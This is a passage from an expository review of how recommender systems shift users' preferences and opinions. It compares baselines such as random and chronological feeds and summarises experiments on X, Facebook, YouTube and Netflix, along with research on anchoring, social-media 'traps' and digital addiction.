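These results come from scoring the recommenders with full knowledge of how the users worked. A company would have to rely on the trained network's estimates, so the researchers also scored the recommenders with those. The estimates imply that the unpenalised long-horizon recommender was 4.30 from the starting preferences and 3.53 from the natural shifts, but the true distances were 7.57 and 8.58. The network therefore underestimated the distance from the natural shifts by more than half, in the case where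 a warning mattered most. It still ranked both penalised long-horizon recommenders it scored above both unpenalised ones, so it was more useful for choosing between recommenders than for measuring the harm one might do.

The data probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. In half of the 10,000 simulated histories, the recommender had shown a random mix of content 80% of the time, so the network had plenty of data on how users develop under a random feed. Few platforms have shown many people random posts for long.

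### Choosing another baseline

A random feed is an odd baseline for a real app. A random draw from everything on a video platform would be mostly clips in languages Ines doesn't speak and videos of strangers' school concerts, and she would probably delete the app within a day. A random feed can also change people, as it slowly did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues.

Suppose Ines's liking for running videos was 0.2 in March and is 0.8 in June, and she now watches nothing else. The other figures here are invented, but they show how the answer for one person could depend on the baseline.

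| Baseline | Her liking for running by June under the baseline | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting preferences | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No app | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Random feed | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chronological feed | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Without the app, her sister would still have taken up running in April. With a chronological feed, she would have seen every post from the running accounts she follows. If giving up the app had meant joining her sister's running club, she might have reached 0.9, which would mean the app had kept her below that level.

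*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes the chronological feed as a legal standard because users choose whom to follow and so have in some sense consented to its contents. The framework would require the platform's feed to be similar enough to the chronological feed that a user would make similar later decisions after seeing either one, such as what to eat for dinner or whom to vote for.

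In their audit, the auditor asks the platform for both feeds for an invented user, fits a statistical model to each, and checks whether the two models differ by more than chance would explain. This protects privacy and lets the platform keep its code secret. But the audit measures only a difference in what people see, not in what they decide, and someone could see very different posts without changing, or change a great deal because of a few posts.

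The audit's result also depends on the length of the feeds. Suppose the auditor measures only the share of posts about running and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With ten posts in each feed, a platform that showed seven about running would narrowly pass against a baseline feed with three. With a hundred posts in each, a platform that showed 70 against a baseline of 30 would easily fail. Cen and colleagues also acknowledge that a user who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline feed full of conspiracy theories, and that their rule would let the platform keep showing that user such theories.

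The baseline can also be no system at all. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study before the 2018 American election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, but also followed the news less. Such a study measures the effect of the whole service, including friends' messages and the time people got back, so it can't show how much the recommender contributed.

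The comparison closest to the definition of an induced shift is with the user's counterfactual self, the same person at the same date after a different feed. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to estimate that self's preferences. Their forecasts begin with users whom an older recommender may already have changed, so they train another network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices. They then simulate the whole history again with a different recommender. In their tests, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than forecasts of the future, partly because errors in the inferred initial preferences carry over into the rest of the simulation.

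Researchers have also used software in place of the counterfactual self. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) gave several automated accounts the same viewing history so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then watched what the real user had gone on to watch, while the others chose recommended videos by fixed rules. If the account copying the user watched 30% partisan videos and a rule-following account watched 20%, the method would attribute 20 percentage points to the recommender and the other 10 to the user's own preferences.

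The method separates the short-term effect of recommendations on what people watch from the effect of their own preferences, without asking anyone about their tastes. It can't show where those preferences came from. If years of recommendations had made a user more partisan, the method would count that partisanship among the user's own preferences. The bots have no tastes that could change, so they can't reproduce this effect.

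### Limits on size and speed

Kanwal and Tran proposed a more general rule in 2026, which they call bounded influence. They accept that any heavily used system will change its users' preferences, but they object to large or rapid changes that come mainly from the system, especially if these leave the person worse off. Their example is a recommender whose short, exciting clips gradually make people less able to enjoy anything long.

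At each moment t, the rule compares the average preferences expected under the recommender with those expected under a baseline, using some measure of distance, to get a gap Δ(t). A recommender is acceptable only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t,

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is meant to limit its speed. The baseline can vary with the setting. For teaching software, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a pupil's development with what a human tutor would have brought about.

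As the rule is written, δ limits how large the gap may be at any moment, not how fast it may grow. With δ set at 0.5, a recommender could open a gap of 0.5 in a single step and keep it there, if the budget allowed. A recommender that widened the gap by only 0.01 per step would break the rule at step 51. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap the change in the gap per step.

Because the budget adds up the gap at every step, a small change that lasts counts for more and more. A steady gap of 0.1 would use up a budget of 5 after 50 steps, even if the person changed only once and has been content ever since. A lasting love of fado would therefore count as continuing influence, while an intense enthusiasm that ended within a week might use almost none of the budget.

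Kanwal and Tran don't specify a single measure of distance. Straight-line distance suits preferences expressed as a list of numbers. If preferences are probabilities of choosing different things, they suggest measures for comparing probabilities, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. These distances can't be negative, and they would count the lost interest in local news that Carroll and colleagues' score leaves out.

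The rule can also miss changes because it averages preferences before comparing them. If a recommender is equally likely to turn a moderate user into a committed left-winger or a committed right-winger, the average stays in the middle and the gap is zero. Carroll and colleagues' score compares each possible outcome with the baseline before averaging, so it would count both changes.

Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring shifts in unobservable preferences by comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation. Researchers could offer the same ten videos to people who had used the recommender and to people who had used the baseline feed. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second picked a running video, the 30-percentage-point difference would be an easily understood measure of the shift. As with any change in choices, researchers would still need to check whether beliefs, moods or habits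 explained it. Kanwal and Tran report no experiment and give no values for B or δ, so nobody yet knows which real recommenders would pass.

### If no baseline is neutral

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* discusses the amplification of content, usually defined as the extra reach an algorithm gives a post compared with some neutral alternative. It argues that a baseline taken from the present state of any part of the system assumes away the bias and amplification that produced that state. The same problem affects all comparisons of this kind.

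The argument applies equally to preferences. Suppose Ines follows forty runners, and her app suggested thirty of them. Her chronological feed is then full of running because of earlier recommendations, so comparing it with her usual feed will make the recommender look nearly harmless. Her starting preferences are a flawed baseline for the same reason if the measurements start after she has used the app for years. A random feed draws on videos that people made in the hope that the app would recommend them. Giving up the app in June would not make her the person she would have been if she had never installed it.

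This is a strong reason not to call any baseline the true one, but comparisons can still be useful. A company choosing between two recommenders for next year needs to know how its present users would develop under each, and past influence on those users is common to both options. That influence matters much more when the question is what the company has done to people over the last ten years, because no feed available today can supply the missing history.

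Carroll and colleagues also need less from a baseline than the objection supposes. They treat a large distance from it as a reason to look more closely at a recommender, and they expect to flag some that are safe. They don't claim that a random feed is neutral or that departures from it are harmful. A high score for the fado lover would then be a tolerable false alarm, because a reviewer would see that he had discovered Portuguese music and take no further action.

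The reply deals well with false alarms but not with missed cases. If someone's interest in gambling would have grown under a random feed, a recommender that also increases it may not be flagged, while one that draws them away from gambling would show a large distance from that baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing a system against no intervention is inadequate where people are already heading for addiction or violence. A company could reduce the problem by using several baselines and investigating whenever the shift from any one of them is large, but it would still miss a harm common to all of them.

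The reply also doesn't cover the penalised recommenders that Carroll and colleagues trained. A flagged case goes to a person who can decide that the change is welcome, whereas a penalty in training makes the change less likely without anyone reviewing it. Carroll and colleagues recognise part of this danger, since they don't want a system that works to keep people's preferences fixed. Adding the natural-shift baseline allows for changes that a random feed would have caused, but not for good changes that only a well-chosen recommendation could have started, so a streaming service trained this way might never have played the heavy metal fan his first fado song.

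## What have experiments with real users found?

Carroll and colleagues' forecasts were for simulated users. Researchers who experiment on real users have mostly measured political opinions, which can change because of new beliefs as well as new preferences. There is less evidence on tastes in films or jokes, and it is harder to interpret.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared X's algorithmic "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed, without the company's help. In July 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they normally used. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned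 feed always or most of the time.

This produced two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, some stayed on it and others switched to the algorithmic one. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, some stayed on it and others switched to the chronological one.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
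|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who kept the chronological feed to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 1.8 to 13.0 points for Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, those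 who switched the algorithm on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. These estimates were precise and close to zero. Well-being didn't change detectably either. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), an announcement from the University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers is based, suggests that political identity may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

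Policy priorities are the closest of these outcomes to preferences. But someone may rank crime first because a series of posts convinced them it was rising, and the survey can't distinguish that from caring more about crime.

### Why switching off did so little

The researchers attribute the result to the algorithm changing whom people followed. They collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants. The algorithmic feeds had fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological ones (11% against 27%) and more from political activists (27% against 22%). The algorithm also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds, which many of them no longer looked at, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had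 never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

The two comparisons involve different kinds of people, however. Users have to deliberately choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on traits like these and got similar results. They couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to reject the algorithm and to react more strongly when it came back.

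Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that its effects last is therefore based on the contrast between the two groups and the evidence about followed accounts. A direct test would switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithm for seven weeks, switch them back for another seven, and compare them with users who kept the chronological feed throughout.

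### What a removal experiment can miss

Suppose a recommender changes a new user's opinion by p + s, where p disappears when the recommender is switched off and s remains. Switching it off for an established user then changes the opinion by −p. If p is 0.01 and s is 0.11, an experiment that switches the recommender on for new users finds an effect of 0.12, while one that switches it off for established users finds an effect of −0.01. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would conclude that the recommender had almost no influence.

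During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta ran the second kind of experiment. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the default algorithms to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, the researchers detected no change in users' political attitudes or polarisation. In another part of the 2020 research, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) concluded that *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

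Many readers took such results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect. The X experiment greatly weakens that inference, because Meta's users had already built their networks with the algorithm running. But the X experiment doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had a lasting effect. Guess and colleagues would have found the same result if both p and s were zero on Facebook, and they had no group of newcomers with which to distinguish that case from a lasting effect.

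The published criticism *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made a series of temporary emergency changes to its news feed algorithm around the election, which the study's conclusions did not account for. The baseline was therefore partly an emergency version of the recommender, which matters most for the findings about untrustworthy content.

When people leave a platform entirely, they stop seeing posts from accounts they follow as well as posts the algorithm recommends. Gauthier and colleagues think this may be why leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in 2018 but switching off its algorithm in 2020 did not. Another experiment in which people left Facebook, in 2020, found a reduction in self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

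Changing a feed can still have a visible effect if researchers target the right content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser tool to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, 1,256 Americans took part in the summer of 2024. The reranking changed how people felt about the opposing party, a kind of outcome that hadn't changed in the other X experiment or in Meta's. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, it showed people less incivility but more untrustworthy content.

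### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Critics have accused YouTube of recommending videos that lead ordinary viewers towards extreme views. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

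In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. Two of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the video they had just seen for half of the participants, and three did for the other half. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and immediately after it, and the researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

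With slanted recommendations, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives than with balanced recommendations. But if people had picked at random, the extra slanted videos on offer would have moved the shares by about 12 points. So these shifts are no evidence that anyone's taste for partisan videos grew.

Opinions barely moved, and most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where opinions shifted in a conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative. For moderates, the choice of first video had clearer effects than the choice of recommender.

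Liu and colleagues also tested the "rabbit hole" theory, that videos become more extreme as a session goes on. In the YouTube recommendations they had collected, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones. For the fourth experiment, they therefore constructed artificial sequences of increasingly extreme videos and assigned people to watch them. They found only minimal changes in attitudes across all four experiments.

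These experiments are good tests of whether a slanted recommender can quickly radicalise large numbers of people, and it seems that it can't, at least on these two issues. They are weaker tests of YouTube's total influence, because both groups had a recommender and the difference between them was one video in four. Liu and colleagues mention a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Those participants were also established users, so the experiment could have missed a lasting effect of earlier recommendations, as on Facebook.

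### Does a displayed rating change what people like?

Some recommenders show users a prediction of how much they will enjoy an item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) asked whether seeing this prediction moves users' own ratings closer to it, an effect called anchoring.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Some saw an invented prediction, either 1.5 or 4.5, which they believed came from a recommender. Those who saw the high prediction before watching rated the episode 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low one before watching and 3.22 for those who saw no prediction.

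The gap was almost the same when people saw the number after watching instead of before, with average ratings of 3.43 and 2.88. A number seen afterwards can't have changed how much people enjoyed watching, so the researchers concluded that it probably affects people when they are deciding what rating to give. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, which suggests that people were treating the prediction as information and not just moving their ratings towards any number they saw.

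A second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers showed some people its true prediction for a programme, and raised or lowered the prediction by 1.5 stars for others. People shown raised predictions saw a number 3 stars higher than people shown lowered ones, and they rated the programme 0.52 stars higher, or about 0.17 stars for each star of distortion. True predictions had no noticeable effect. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the distortion.

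The journal version of this research, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), concludes that preference ratings are malleable. That is right about the ratings, but the timing result is a reason to doubt that the underlying tastes had changed. The researchers did not ask participants a week later whether they wanted to see another episode. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues note in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) that recommendations also affect economic behaviour.

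Even a temporary effect on ratings can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose it wrongly predicts 4 stars for a film the user would have given 3. If the user's rating rises by 0.17, the effect found in the second experiment, the system records 3.17 and calculates an error of 0.83 instead of 1. It then trains on a rating that it helped to produce.

### What Netflix changed

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on entertainment, covering what 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers watched over 60 days from February to April 2025. Netflix gave some of them every improvement it made to its recommender during that time and kept the others on the version in use at the start. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

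With the improved recommender, people watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more different titles. Recommendations shifted away from the biggest hits, the top 5% of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones. Viewing shifted in the same direction, but by less. A standard index of concentration, which adds the squares of the titles' shares, fell 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

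Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which nobody's tastes change. A viewer chooses the title with the highest value of

V = U + b,

where U is how much they would enjoy the title, and b is a bonus that applies only if Netflix recommends it. The bonus represents the trouble of searching that a recommendation saves. Suppose a viewer would get 0.6 from a hit drama and 0.4 from an obscure heist film, and b is 0.3. If Netflix recommends the drama, it scores 0.9 against 0.4 and the viewer plays it. If Netflix recommends the heist film, it scores 0.7 against 0.6, and the viewer plays that instead. What they watch has changed completely, and U has not changed at all.

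In this invented case, the recommendation led the viewer to something they would enjoy less. The Netflix data look more favourable. People watched 1.3% more titles for a substantial time on the first day and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. The share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly, perhaps because people also tried titles they would otherwise have skipped. Overall, viewers seem to have found a few more titles they liked, and the average title suited them about as well as before.

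The experiment can't show that tastes stayed the same, because the model assumes that they did. Subscribers might have started to enjoy heist films more after watching several, and the viewing figures could look the same as if their tastes hadn't changed. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of having recommendations, which account for about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, because the baseline was a version of the recommender at most two months older.

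### After the recommender is gone

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people different recommendations for a while, removed the difference, and then checked whether they still chose differently from the same options.

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied comes closest to testing what people enjoy once a recommender's influence is removed, but only the campaign ended, and the retrained recommender kept serving different videos. In the X experiment, people did stop getting the algorithmic feed, but the survey covered politics rather than what they enjoyed, and the accounts they followed continued to shape their feeds.

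Netflix has already run an experiment, reported in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), that could serve as the first half of such a test. Researchers divided users into eight groups of about a million each and assigned each group a category, such as films or unscripted programmes. For five weeks, they replaced some of the titles that users would have seen with titles from their group's category. They wanted to check a model of how recommendations affect choices.

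For the second half, Netflix could show all eight groups the same titles in the same positions for several weeks, using a recommender that had not learned from the previous five weeks. If the group that had seen extra unscripted programmes still chose more of them, the current recommendations could not explain the difference, but habit or discovery still might. Della Lena and colleagues' model implies that a final period in which everyone sampled a wide range of programmes would help to rule out discovery. The whole test might take a few months, which is not long for a company that already runs experiments on millions of people.

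### Longer exposure and younger users

Seven weeks is long for an experiment, but people use platforms for years. The effect on X over seven weeks can't simply be scaled up to estimate the effect over a decade. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held opinions much like those of people who had been using it all along (42.5% against 43.3% on policy priorities, and 40.9% against 41.0% on Zelensky). If the effect kept growing at the same pace, the long-term users should have been much further to the right.

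This suggests that the effect levels off, but the comparison isn't random, so the long-term users may have started out with different opinions. X had also changed hands less than a year earlier, so these users had not spent years with the 2023 version of the algorithm. The outside researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) regard the long-term effect as unknown. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, says the effect could grow or fade, and that the study can't show what would happen to someone new to the platform.

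The participants on X were about 50 years old on average and had used the platform for years, so the results provide very little evidence about teenagers. Young people may have less settled tastes and opinions, which could make them easier to influence but could also make any one influence less likely to last.

### Averages and rare cases

An average effect of 5.5 percentage points means that among 1,000 people like those who switched the algorithm on, about 55 more would call the Trump investigations unacceptable. The estimate doesn't apply to everyone who uses X. Three-quarters of participants already had the algorithmic feed, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among occasional users.

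An average close to zero can also hide large changes in a few people. Suppose slanted videos moved one viewer in a hundred halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and didn't change anyone else's opinion. The average would shift by 0.005, well below the smallest effect their experiments could reliably detect. On a platform with two billion users, one in a hundred is twenty million people. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. Detecting such effects would take much larger samples, or a way to identify in advance who is at risk.

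### When the recommender changes what people make

All these experiments compare people who use the same platform at the same time, so they can't detect a change that reaches everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which posts spread and adjust what they post, which gradually changes what is available to every reader. Suppose this has raised everyone's hostility by 5 points on some scale, whichever feed they use, and that seeing the algorithmic feed adds 1 more. An experiment would compare a rise of 6 points with a rise of 5 and measure an effect of 1.

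*From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that social media users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. The research suggests that rewarding accuracy can reduce misinformation without reducing engagement, so what people learn to post depends partly on what the platform rewards. But it doesn't establish how much this learning has changed what whole populations want.

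The change in supply may also benefit viewers. Aridor and colleagues conclude that investing in moderately popular titles becomes more profitable as recommenders improve, because the system can find the people who would like them. If studios invest more in such films, viewers will have more of them to choose from, including viewers whose own recommender never changed. A comparison between two groups of subscribers would not measure this benefit either.

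Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users received either a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a redesigned feed that gave less prominence to accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the redesigned feed reduced contentious political content without making the platform less enjoyable. However, 2,000 readers are too few to change what people write across the whole network. If everyone had the redesigned feed, angry posts would reach fewer readers and their writers might stop posting them or change their tone, so the effect could be larger than the experiment found.

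To measure effects on a whole system, researchers would have to vary the recommender for entire communities. An experiment proposed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments before running them, would go part of the way. It would divide a news feed's users among nine separate "worlds" with three different ranking rules, and the users' responses in each world would determine what ranked highly there next. This would show how early clicks lead to more clicks. It would also show what publishers learn to write, but only if they could tell the worlds apart and wrote differently for each.

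## Can money or reported well-being capture the harm?

The experiments on X, YouTube and Netflix measured changes in what people thought and watched. Showing harm also requires evidence that someone is worse off, which economists usually measure in money. Consumer surplus is a product's monetary value to a person minus the price they pay. Someone who would pay up to $5 for a coffee and gets it for $3 has a surplus of $2. Most social media is free, so users' surplus is the service's full value to them.

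Researchers can estimate that amount by asking what people would pay to keep a service, or what they would accept to give it up. The two answers often differ. A student with $20 to spare can't pay $50 to keep TikTok for a month, but could still refuse $50 to give it up. People also tend to demand more to give up something they already have than they would pay to get it.

### Students who would pay to switch TikTok off

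Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students both kinds of question. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs.

A 2024 draft of the paper describes a method for encouraging honest answers. A computer would draw a payment at random, and a student would receive it and have to deactivate only if it was higher than the sum they had asked for. Someone who needs $50 but asks for $80 could miss a $60 payment they would have been glad to take. If they ask for $30, they could have to give up the app for $40.

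The researchers then repeated the question, but told students that every other participant at their university would also get an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to lose access together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Product market traps in social media*.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
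|---|---|---|
| Users would accept, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would accept, if others also had offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, to switch it off for the campus | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay, to switch it off | $43 | $9 |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 to the average user. Yet the same users would, on average, have paid to get rid of it, as long as everyone else lost it too. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for this. Non-users were even more willing to pay, so including them raises the average amounts.

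To explain this, let u(1, X) be how well off someone is on the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) how well off they are without it. A world with no platform, u(0, 0), counts as zero. The usual surplus is

u(1, X) − u(0, X),

while the surplus from the platform's existence is

u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X).

For the average TikTok user, u(1, X) is −$24. A usual surplus of $55 implies that u(0, X) is −$79. Using TikTok leaves this person $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it, but being the only one without it would leave them $79 worse off, so they stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

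They also ran the experiment with navigation apps, and students placed a clearly positive value on having those apps exist. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a general dislike of apps or a quirk of the questions.

The amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. No campus-wide deactivation took place, because it required two-thirds of a university's students and the researchers never recruited that many. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week shutdown on their campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some users may want a month off together without wanting to lose the app permanently.

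A trap like this can form without anyone's tastes changing. A student could want the same things before and after joining TikTok, and be worse off only because everyone else joined. The experiment also covered the whole platform, not just its recommender, as did the studies in which people left Facebook. *Non-User Externalities* (2026), by Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, reports survey evidence from 25 product markets in which harm to non-users is common.

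### Separating habit from temptation

Earlier experiments looked for harm within individual users. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the 2018 Facebook study that Kanwal and Tran describe, in which people deactivated their accounts for four weeks. The median user valued four weeks of Facebook at $100. After the experiment, people who had deactivated used Facebook much less and valued it less. The researchers suggested that the usual measures may therefore overstate consumer surplus.

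Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, then tried to find out how much social media use comes from habit and how much from poor self-control. In their model, a person carries a stock of past use, s, which changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ),

where xₜ is use in period t and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the stock lasts into the next period. The larger the stock, the more attractive each further hour becomes. This is habit. Temptation is an extra pull, γxₜ, that the person feels when choosing but leaves out when planning. Someone with a strong habit and no temptation uses the app a lot and does what they planned. Someone with temptation uses it more than they planned.

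The 2020 experiment covered about 2,000 American adults and six kinds of app, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's, and in the following three weeks it was 12 minutes below. Without habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

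To measure self-control, they gave another random group a tool for limiting their own daily phone use, with limits taking effect the next day. Although nobody was paid to use it, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. People would also give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks with the tool. Someone who trusted themselves to follow their plans would have no reason to restrict their own phone.

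Habit makes the effect of temptation larger. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes a day directly, and every lasting extra minute adds another half-minute through habit. The extra use then settles at 40 minutes a day (20 + 10 + 5 + ...). Allcott and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, and on a sample of volunteers during the first months of the pandemic.

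In a later summary, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the resulting loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. They stress that people can overuse a product and still gain a great deal from it. They also report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

This method counts departures from a person's plans as losses. It works well for someone who means to stop at ten o'clock and is still scrolling at midnight. But a recommender might also change the plan. If, after a year of celebrity gossip, someone plans to watch two hours a night and does so, the method detects no self-control problem, even if they would hardly have wanted this a year earlier.

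### When $50 could be a gain or a dependence

Allcott and colleagues point out that habit alone doesn't necessarily make people worse off, because it can reflect learning or an investment that brings benefits later. A money value doesn't distinguish such a habit from a harmful one. Suppose a user would pay $5 a month for an app at first and $50 a month after a year of use. The increase could mean that the app now benefits them more or that they have become dependent on it.

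Both are possible because surplus is the gap between life with the app and life without it. The invented figures in the table are money values for how well the user's month goes.

| | With the app | Without the app | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $105 | $100 | $5 |
| A year later, after a gain | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| A year later, after a dependence | $105 | $55 | $50 |
| A year later, with a dependence and less enjoyment | $80 | $30 | $50 |

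The fado lover may have made the gain. If the streaming service closed, his evenings would be about as good as they were before he used it. Someone who can no longer fall asleep without scrolling has become dependent, because the app does no more for them than it did at first but a night without it is now miserable. In the last row, the user is $25 a month worse off than at the start, yet a company could still report that the value of its app had risen tenfold. Counting the full $50 as welfare also assumes that acquired wants deserve the same weight as any others, which philosophers dispute.

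The model in *Digital Addiction* allows for both cases because it includes a term φsₜ, the direct effect of the stock of past use (sₜ) on present satisfaction, and φ can be positive or negative. But today's choice doesn't change today's stock, so it reveals φ only if people take into account the habits they are building. Participants mostly didn't take them into account. They predicted quite accurately how the payments would affect their later use, but in the three weeks before the payments began, they cut their use by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for people who fully consider their future habits.

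Bursztyn and colleagues could ask students about a month without TikTok on campus because such a month is possible in principle. Nobody can offer Ines the June she would have had if she had never installed her app. A researcher could ask what that June would be worth to her, but she would answer based on the tastes she has now.

A few weeks without the app might help separate the two cases. If the $50 mostly reflects dependence, it should shrink as the habit fades, and the value people placed on Facebook did fall after four weeks away. But that doesn't prove they had been dependent. They may have discovered that evenings without Facebook were better than they expected, or drifted away from the groups that had made it useful. The fado lover might also miss his music less after a month without it, even if loving it had never made him worse off.

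### Asking people how they feel

Reported well-being doesn't depend on what people currently want. Researchers ask how happy, anxious or satisfied people have been, and compare those who used a service with those who did not. Someone can demand $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks and still feel better without it. In 2018, people who had deactivated Facebook reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had not.

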